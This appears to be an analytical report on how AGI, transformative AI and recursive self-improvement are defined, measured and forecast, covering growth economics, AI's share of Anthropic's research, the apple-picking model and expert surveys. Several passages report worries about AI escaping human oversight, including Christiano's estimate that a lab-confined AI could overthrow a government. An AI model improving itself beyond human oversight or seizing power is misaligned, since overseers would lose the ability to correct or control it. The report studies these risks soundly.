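A practical reason for the drift is that an economic model needs an assumption about what AI does, such as "machines can do every task", before it can produce a result about growth. "A change as large as the Industrial Revolution" is the kind of result the model is supposed to produce, so it can't be the starting assumption. But a model that assumes full automation leaves out the cases Karnofsky wanted the broader term to cover, such as an AI that transforms one science while people keep their jobs.

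### Knowing before it is over

One objection to defining AI by its effects is that nobody can confirm the effects until they have happened. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date the Industrial Revolution in Britain from the mid-eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. A statistician in 1790 could not have known that the slight acceleration in growth would last. A government that waited for similar proof about AI would be too late to prepare for the transition.

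One reply is to date TAI from when the outcome becomes unavoidable. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy's forecasts don't necessarily mean that AI's full impact will have arrived by a given year, only that it may be more or less "locked in" by then. This is sensible for a funder, who has to act early, but it is hard to use as a test because people at the time will disagree about what is locked in, and only later events can settle the question.

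Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone instead define each level by AI's *potential* to cause the change, because nobody can be certain in advance whether it will. People can therefore apply the label early, but the label becomes a forecast. Two people who agree about everything an AI can do may still disagree about whether it is transformative, because they expect firms and governments to do different things.

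The indicators in the draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues are probably the most useful answer, because some of them should move before output does. Interest rates and share prices reflect what investors expect, and the proportion of an occupation's tasks that machines can take over may rise before wages or employment react. Investors are often wrong, and none of these indicators proves that a transformation is coming, but governments can watch them in the meantime.

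Waiting may not settle the matter either, because a transformation may not show up in GDP. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) shows how measured growth can slow even while the economy's capacity to produce accelerates. GDP growth is the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose people spend half their money on factory goods, whose quantity grows by 4% a year, and half on live performances, whose quantity doesn't grow. GDP grows by 2%. Then AI makes factory output double every year, and the goods become so cheap that they take only 1% of spending. GDP growth falls to 1%, although factory output is growing 25 times as fast as before. Statisticians also struggle to count free digital goods and improvements in the quality of services, as Agrawal and colleagues mention.

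A change that everyone would call transformative can therefore fall short of a growth threshold, which is a reason to keep Karnofsky's broader definition alongside any numerical one.

### Growth as a definition and as a prediction

If TAI means AI that makes the economy grow by 30% a year, then "TAI will cause rapid growth" is true by definition and predicts nothing. The definition also means, as Davidson notes, that good reasons to expect growth of about 3% until 2100 would rule out TAI this century. That would hold even if AI could do every job by 2050, so long as something else, such as an energy shortage, held output back. A forecast of TAI in this sense combines a forecast about AI with one about the economy, and someone who rejects it may disagree with either one.

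Davidson's own argument avoids the problem by treating human-level AI and 30% growth separately. Davidson gives a probability above 30% that human-level AI will arrive early enough for growth to reach 30% by 2100, and a probability above one in three that growth would reach 30% given such AI. Multiplying these probabilities gives the report's overall figure of at least 10%. The second probability is an empirical claim rather than something true by definition, since it leaves a chance of up to two in three that growth stays below 30% even with such AI. The full Open Philanthropy report calls such growth "plausible but far from certain".

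Trammell and Korinek avoid most of the circularity as well. Their definition requires that capital be able to drive growth alone, but it sets no minimum rate. Growth driven by capital could still be slow if people saved almost nothing or if machines took a very long time to build more machines. The radical acceleration they expect is therefore a prediction that could be wrong.

The objection concerns only growth. Even the 30% definition doesn't determine what happens to wages, employment or the labour share. An economy could double every two and a half years while its workers became richer or poorer, and predicting which requires further assumptions about what people can still do that machines can't.

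### The measured effect so far

AI has clearly changed what American companies spend money on. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts spending on data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. This already exceeds the telecoms and fibre boom of the late 1990s. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was above its 2015–2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP.

Furman estimated the extra spending's effect on the economy by running the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without it. In the model, the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment comes from abroad and imports don't add to American GDP. The rise in share prices that accompanied the boom has mattered more, since it encourages people to spend. Together, the extra spending and higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage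 points. Data centres alone account for only about 0.1 points of that fall.

The 0.6% has built up since mid-2024, so it has added roughly 0.3 percentage points a year to growth. Reaching Davidson's threshold would take about 27 extra points every year, and reaching the lowest version of the TFP threshold would take 1.8 extra points of productivity growth. Furman, in *What If?*, warns that the Fed's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. But even if the true effect were several times larger, growth would still be far below 30%.

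A more basic reason not to read the 0.6% as a small amount of transformation is that it measures the effect of spending money on AI and owning AI shares, and leaves out anything the AI itself produces. The effect could also reverse. The model is nearly symmetric, so Furman estimates that if the investment stopped and the share gains vanished, growth would lose about half a percentage point in the following year. All three of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's levels require practically irreversible change, so an effect that can be undone this way doesn't meet even the lowest.

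Productivity is the better measure, and AI's effect on it so far appears small. Furman sees early signs of gains from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find only small effects on national productivity. Productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think most of the rise came before generative AI could have caused it. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. American TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025, slightly below its long-run average and less than a third of the 2.7% needed to meet the lowest threshold.

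AI looks closer in impact to electricity than to the Industrial Revolution. Carollo and colleagues think it already has the features of a general-purpose technology, which spreads widely, keeps improving and leads to further inventions. They expect large and lasting productivity gains, though the gains from electricity took decades to appear. They also see AI speeding up research directly, citing examples such as the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That is progress towards the first of Karnofsky's three descriptions, but meeting it still requires AI to develop a world-changing technology without human help.

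## Recursive superintelligence, defined by AI improving AI

One technology that AI might develop without human help is better AI. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the classic argument about where this would lead. I. J. Good was a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. The argument has four steps:

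1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

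The third step is almost true by definition if "better" means better than anything people could design. But the argument needs the new machine to be better than the ultraintelligent machine that designed it, or the process stops after one round. If people designed the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it can probably improve on their work. Good compares the machine with a single person, though, and people design advanced machines in large teams. A machine that is a better engineer than any individual might still be unable to improve on what thousands of engineers built over many years, unless many copies of it can work together.

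The fourth step is weaker. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 50% better, which designs one that is 25% better, and the percentage gain keeps halving. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is more than 2.4 times as good as the first. An explosion requires that the gains don't shrink like this, and whether they do depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

Good also assumed that the machine would already be superintelligent when it started designing successors, and thought people would have to understand the human brain or human thought better to build it. People now usually expect AI to become good at AI research while it is still worse than people at other things, and then to produce superintelligence through that research. This is a weaker starting assumption, because AI only has to match people in one profession, but it leaves more room for the process to fail,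 because AI must get through many rounds of improvement before it surpasses people at everything.

### Superintelligence as a level of ability

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in ...". This definition applies regardless of how the intellect came to exist. The intellect could be an AI that people designed, an AI that other AIs designed, or a copy of a human brain running on a very fast computer, which is one of the routes Bostrom considered.

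Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, requiring artificial superintelligence (ASI) to outperform large groups of human experts, rather than individuals, at virtually every task people care about. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology of 2010. ASI should reliably do better than that group, and in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the group's technology because it could otherwise build its own ASI and have it solve the problem.

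An AI that was a better lawyer, chemist and composer than any living person would meet Bostrom's definition, if "humans" in that definition means individuals. But it would not be ASI in DeepMind's sense if a large pharmaceutical company could still develop drugs that the AI couldn't.

DeepMind also starts from a lower bar for AGI than the work-based definitions set. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for AI that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, and the median person can't do AI research. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, but their definition doesn't require AI research to be one of them.

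### Either half can happen without the other

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that AI can improve itself without becoming superintelligent. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, and each version's games became training data for a better one. It reached a superhuman level but could only play board games.

Whether AlphaZero counts as self-improvement depends on how broadly one uses the term, since it did not rewrite its own code. Genewein and colleagues include it because they distinguish three ways for AI to improve AI. First, AI can produce better designs, including programs, chips and training methods. Second, it can produce data, such as proofs, software tools or worked solutions, that later models learn from or look up. Third, groups of AI agents can divide up their work and use the resources they save to specialise further. Only the first fits the narrow meaning of recursive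 self-improvement.

The rules of Go determine who won, so AlphaZero had a reliable score to train on. No comparable score exists for general intelligence, especially above the human level. If neither people nor AI graders can tell a better model from one that merely looks better, further rounds of training may achieve nothing or make the model worse. Genewein and colleagues consider this one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive improvement. They also cite evidence that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can degenerate, though careful selection of the output may prevent this.

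Superintelligence without recursive improvement is just as conceivable. Suppose people build an AI as good as a human expert at everything, then run a million copies, each working ten times as fast as a person. In one year the copies do ten million person-years of work. DeepMind's hypothetical group of 20,000 experts does 200,000 in ten years. If the copies cooperate well and the problem can be divided among them, they could pass the test for ASI even though no AI has improved another. More copies help less if each has only median ability, since a million people who know no topology are unlikely to prove a hard topology theorem.

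How AI systems are organised could also make a difference. Human companies need layers of management because one person can talk to only a few others at a time. An AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues think groups of AI systems could include fully automated corporations. New kinds of algorithm are another route, but they think true paradigm shifts are nearly impossible to forecast.

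These routes can reinforce one another. An AI company that got rich by running millions of copies could spend the money on research, and some of the copies could do that research. It might be hard to tell afterwards which route had led to superintelligence.

### From research assistant to closed loop

People in an AI laboratory choose problems, write code, run experiments and interpret the results. At first, AI helps them work faster. Genewein and colleagues say weak forms of recursive improvement are arguably under way at this stage. Their examples include automated searches for better neural-network designs, automatic tuning of training settings and AI-assisted chip design, some of which are older than today's chatbots.

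In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use "recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, when an AI can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They write that "we are not there yet" and that reaching this stage isn't inevitable. Under their definition, an AI that did 95% of the research while people chose the problems would not qualify.

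Favaro and Clark still expect people to check the work of a fully automated laboratory. Their colleague Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, seems to use "recursive self-improvement" in a compatible way. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which implies that it is possible with oversight. The two uses agree only if overseeing research doesn't count as taking part in it. That distinction is subtle, because a person who can reject a proposed model has some influence over the next one.

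The third development is a loop in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. This is closest to Good's intelligence explosion. In the METR note *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) call AI research self-sustaining only if each generation of AI, without human input, improves the next by more than the previous generation did.

AI progress could accelerate before AI can do all the research itself. Cunningham and Shetty divide existing economic models into "early" ones, in which AI makes human researchers more productive, and "late" ones, in which AI can already replace them and the cost of computing is the main limit. Some of the early models also predict explosive growth. Conversely, a laboratory could automate all its research without any lasting acceleration if its experiments took as long as before. Anthropic already met a smaller version of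 this problem when Claude began producing much more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

If AI does much of a laboratory's work but people still direct it, the laboratory is therefore improving AI recursively by DeepMind's broad standard, but not by Anthropic's. Writers often add "full" to show they mean the stricter version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, for example, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes today's faster progress from "full RSI", and says a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

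The phrase "recursive superintelligence" appears to be rare, and the common term is "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who developed it in the 2000s and 2010s. OpenAI used the same term in a December 2025 post about the dangers, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Favaro and Clark sometimes write "recursive intelligence" but never "recursive superintelligence". Genewein and colleagues discuss recursive improvement and ASI separately. The phrase is useful mainly as a name for the prediction that recursive improvement will continue until it reaches superintelligence.

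### How much AI research AI now does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's research AI performs. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the estimate depends partly on how well those models judge AI's contribution.

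Leading a piece of work doesn't mean doing it alone. KSL also reports that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work measured, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude worked with people on more than 90% of the research. By Favaro and Clark's definition, then, there was no recursive self-improvement at Anthropic in August, even though about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

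The 26% is AI's share of the work, and it will exaggerate AI's contribution to progress if AI leads many routine experiments while people make the few decisions that matter most. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that Claude's largest remaining weakness is judging which goals to pursue, and two results from Anthropic help show how large that weakness is.

In one experiment, two researchers spent about a week on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Claude agents, designing every experiment themselves, closed 97% of it. The agents took 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as the two researchers combined, and used about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to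 score the answers, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

The other result concerns smaller decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only the work up to that point. The best model of November 2025 proposed a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic had picked moments when researchers chose badly, it also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong. The models proposed a better step in only about 20% of those. Another Claude model judged the proposals in both tests. Claude's judgement was clearly improving, but in spring 2026 it was still well below that of researchers at their best.

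Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models looking capable, so outside evidence matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence available. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

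Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

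If these numbers are right, AI has raised the pace of improvement by about 70%. The 26% of the work that Claude led can't explain all of that. Even if that work had taken no time, research would have been only 35% faster with everything else going at its old pace. So AI must also be speeding up the work that people lead, or the work it leads must contribute more to progress than its 26% share. The first explanation is easy to believe, since Claude has a part in over 90% of the research.

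### Why AI may solve the easier problems first

A doubled pace could be the start of a loop that keeps accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the faster pace could also come from AI quickly using up the improvements within its reach.

Cunningham and Shetty explain this possibility by comparing AI research to picking apples. Each apple is a possible improvement to an AI system. A robot picks apples quickly and cheaply but reaches only the lower part of the tree, while a person is slower but can reach all of it. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share left on the tree is

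λe^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on AI, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on AI appears only in the first term, so it never reduces the number of high apples.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples and the robot can reach 60 of them. For every $1,000 spent, the robot picks half the apples it can still reach, while a person picks a tenth of all the apples left.

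| Spending | Apples left, robot alone | Apples left, person alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 70 | 90 |
| $3,000 | 48 | 73 |
| $6,000 | 41 | 53 |
| $9,000 | 40 | 39 |

The robot is far ahead at first, but the person eventually overtakes it. The best plan is to spend $3,000 on the robot and then switch to the person, because the next $1,000 buys about four apples from the robot and five from the person. A second robot doesn't help, since it can reach only the same apples.

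If AI research works like this, each new AI model brings a burst of progress, then the pace falls until a model with a longer reach arrives. Most earlier economic models imply that better AI permanently raises the pace of research. Cunningham and Shetty expect the bursts to blur together in practice, partly because companies release new models so often. Overall progress could therefore look smooth under either theory. Researchers could test the two theories by keeping a single model working on the same problem and seeing whether its discoveries run out.

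Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which they did. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In about two days it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that worked together, which shortened training by roughly 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements but did not consider them groundbreaking research. In a public competition to train a similar model as fast as possible, entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 records. Two of the records set with AI's help saved about 1% each, while Muon, a new optimisation method invented by people, saved 21%.

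Some of AI's discoveries are substantial. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, and another system beat the best human version of a program used in the protein-folding model AlphaFold by more than 15%. But both were improvements to well-defined programs with a clear measure of success.

This evidence dates from early 2026, when Cunningham and Shetty judged that AI agents could add the equivalent of between a week and a month of professional work before they got stuck. AI's reach has grown a great deal since. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao saying that AI had been good at "knocking off the easiest of the problems", but Genewein and colleagues list much harder results from later in the year, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on quantum computing. The apple-picking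 model allows for this, because a new generation of AI can reach higher, but it does not predict how much higher.

AI might also be able to keep improving itself without making the hardest discoveries. Favaro and Clark argue that breakthroughs like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If they are right, most of the valuable improvements are easy to find. In a version of the model where each improvement helps AI find harder ones, Cunningham and Shetty find that AI can keep improving itself as long as enough easy improvements remain undiscovered. People can add more easy improvements by inventing new methods like Muon, which give AI agents new details to optimise.

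## Whether the three thresholds are one event, and the dates forecast for each

AGI, TAI and recursive superintelligence could all describe roughly the same moment. Steve Newman, who writes the blog *Am I Stronger Yet?*, has argued that most useful definitions of AGI amount to the same thing. If he is right and his argument extends to TAI and recursive superintelligence, a date forecast for any one of them applies to all three.

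There is a good case that the three thresholds are one event. AI research is economically valuable work, so an AI that can do all such work can do AI research, and its developers have strong reason to use it for that. The improved AI could then run factories, design drugs and staff offices, which might change the economy as much as steam power did. The reasoning also works in reverse, since an AI that far exceeded people in nearly all domains could do their jobs.

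Newman (2025), in *Are we on the brink of AGI?*, describes two futures, and in both, ability, effect and process advance together. In the fast one, synthetic training data, AI-accelerated research and AI that learns continuously bring AGI quickly. In the slow one, data runs short, AI keeps struggling with problems that aren't neatly defined, and it improves gradually until 2035 without a transformative effect.

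### Having one without the others

An AI that could replace human workers might not transform the economy if it cost too much. The definition of AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. At that price, few firms would replace anyone. But cost alone would probably not delay the transformation for long. If the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year, as in Genewein and colleagues' example, the AI would cost the same as human labour after about fourteen months. Reorganising firms and changing laws could take much longer.

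AI could also transform the economy before it can do most human work. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) mentions this possibility when comparing forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts seems to take it seriously. The institute asked the panel how important AI would be in 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture, a threshold close to Karnofsky's definition of TAI.

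The same experts' answers to another question imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The comparison is rough, because the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians, and a few very high answers can raise an average a lot. Still, it suggests that some experts expect AI to be transformative without meeting the institute's definition of AGI.

AI could also improve itself inside a laboratory with little effect on jobs elsewhere, as long as the company released none of the new models. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

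Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is more worried about AI that is confined to a laboratory. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. He and Narayanan, who is talking about jobs rather than power, could both be right, because an AI might be able to overthrow a government long before it had replaced the country's nurses.

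Forecasters disagree about whether automating AI research would cause dramatic economic change. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute to find out where they differ most. The sample of eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records of prediction) was too small to settle the question.

The remaining possibility is superintelligence without recursion, which could come from a million copies of an AI designed by humans. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Half of the probability falls between two and thirty years, which is long enough for more computing power and human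 inventions to produce much of the improvement. Recursive improvement could still contribute if superintelligence arrived that slowly, but it would be less necessary.

### When the thresholds would coincide

For all three thresholds to arrive within a few years of one another, several things would have to be true:

- AI's abilities improve evenly, so that it masters the last kinds of work soon after the first.
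- AI that can do AI research can also speed it up greatly, without long waits for experiments and chips.
- The work AI can do includes physical work. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would be enough to change growth dramatically.
- Firms and governments put the AI to work quickly.

The first of these has already partly failed. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner wrote in 2026 that AI's abilities are "highly jagged", so it could meet different definitions of AGI at widely separated dates. If AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, she wrote, it might have met them all at about the same time. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, similarly describes AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. He thinks it clearly fails OpenAI's definition, which he takes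 to mean that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job.

Toner adds that the differences between definitions mattered less when all the milestones were far away. A five-year gap hardly affects a forecast for 2061, but it matters a lot to someone who expects AGI in 2029. People whom Toner considers serious announced in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026 that AGI had arrived, while others still put it a decade or more away. Toner therefore recommends naming a specific milestone, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as people, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

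The best remaining argument for convergence is that progress could be fast, even if it is uneven. If AI becomes good at AI research early and improves itself quickly, it could fill the gaps in its other abilities within months. AGI and superintelligence would then arrive close together, but TAI might not, because someone would still have to build the factories and change the laws. Newman's claim is therefore a reasonable approximation for forecasts several decades ahead. For the next ten years, it holds only if recursive improvement is fast and its results spread quickly.

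### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest survey on the question shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues the year before, about 15% of those they contacted. The paper appeared in a journal in October 2025, when its forecasts were already two years old.

Researchers forecast when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also forecast full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not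 adoption."

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

To get these dates, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth probability curve to the three pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gave, averaged the curves and took the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not the median researcher's answers, though people often call them medians. In 2023, the same method gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037.

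Sarma and colleagues describe the two questions inaccurately. They first define HLMI as machines outperforming humans at every task, which is close to the survey's wording but omits the condition about cost. Later, when they report the 69-year gap, they define it as AI that can do most professions at least as well as an ordinary person. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. It is much easier to satisfy, since an AI could do most professions adequately and still be unable to do hundreds of others. If the survey had used this definition, a later date for FAOL would make sense.

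They also say that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". This is wrong because, under the instruction about feasibility, FAOL would arrive once machines *could* be built for every occupation, even if everyone still had a job. The mistake matters because it suggests that the gap reflects the decades firms might take to adopt AI. Adoption could explain the gap only if respondents ignored the instruction. Some may have, since "full automation of labor" sounds like it refers to actual adoption.

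### What a 69-year gap shows

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore arrive no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or very soon after it if combining tasks into a job is itself difficult. The survey's forecast for FAOL was 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues found this surprising and do not know the reason.

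The researchers point to two differences in how they asked the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so a respondent who worried about a war or a ban on AI research could have given FAOL a later date. Before the FAOL question, respondents also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract.

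Whether the survey asked for a year or a probability also changed the forecast dates, though this should have mattered even less. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, such as 50%, and the other half for the probability that it would happen within a given period, such as 20 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's within 34. Counting from 2023, those dates are 2040 and 2057, and the published date of 2047 combines the two.

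The survey therefore can't support a forecast precise to within a decade, and someone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is reporting the result of one wording. The HLMI date has somewhat more support. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level and extrapolated from the answers, the median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. The direction of change is more reliable than the dates, since both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, HLMI by 13 years and FAOL by 48.

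The survey's respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI has since done important original mathematics, such as its work on the Navier–Stokes equations. This shows that AI researchers in 2023 were poor judges of which abilities would come first, and the order of abilities determines whether the thresholds are reached at different times. It doesn't show that HLMI will also come early, because AI has improved fastest at work with clear right answers, such as mathematics.

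### Forecasts made in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between April 20 and May 11, 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with professionals as they performed in 2025, so the target stays fixed as people improve. A footnote in the same post describes a harder target, AI that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

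Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100 and, assuming it happened by then, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, so they are earlier than the experts' overall forecasts. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 40%. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 under the same condition, so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That is the date to compare with 2047 for HLMI, although HLMI is the harder target because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people. The experts of 2026 therefore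 seem more cautious than the researchers of 2023, despite three years of rapid progress. But the groups and questions differ, so this is not evidence that anyone changed their mind.

When the institute repeated a question, its panel forecast a larger effect from AI the second time. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts' expected level on Silver's scale for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

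The panel also seems to have underestimated near-term progress. It forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Less than three weeks later, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which raised METR's published record by most of the amount predicted for the year.

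Sarma and colleagues mention that older predictions tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were made. The institute's date of 2050 is 24 years ahead, as was the 2047 date in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. But the evidence for the pattern is limited, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which put HLMI about 45 and 37 years ahead, don't fit it.

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Its questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI use specific tests, some involving robotics, so that someone can later decide whether a forecast came true. Passing a fixed set of tests is usually easier than doing most human work, so Sarma and colleagues think these questions probably produce earlier dates than broad surveys do. The 2033 date is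 therefore a forecast of when AI will pass such tests, which may happen before it can replace most workers.

The best-known dates for TAI are older. Grace and colleagues list a median of 2060 from Karnofsky in 2021 and 2040 from Cotra in 2022, whose original 2020 model had given about 2050. Sarma and colleagues report that analyses using newer data in such models now give central estimates around 2030. They present Cotra's result as a date for AGI, although their own chapter on definitions places the model under transformative AI. The confusion is understandable, because these models estimate when there will be enough computing power to match some benchmark, such as the human brain. They forecast when an ability will arrive, and its effect on the economy would come later.

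### Forecasts of superintelligence

The earliest dates come from people who expect AI research to automate itself. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports estimates from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. Daniel Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance of the explosion above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027.

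Erdil's two numbers don't establish a gap of more than a decade between superintelligence and the automation of work, because one is a probability of 20% and the other is a date with a probability of 50%. Someone who thought both events would happen on the same day could give the same answers. Showing whether Erdil expects a gap would take a median date for the explosion, or a date for full automation if the explosion happens.

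Erdil's expectations appear to have moved. When Patel interviewed Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu in April 2025, the opening section was headed "AGI will take another 3 decades", or until about 2055. The heading covers two people and doesn't define AGI, so it isn't certain that Erdil's date for the same event has moved forward by fifteen years.

Other recent forecasts also depend on exactly what they predict. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects that process to produce superintelligence by 2030. Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Because of that condition, his forecast could be correct even if governments or companies do slow it and no such system appears.

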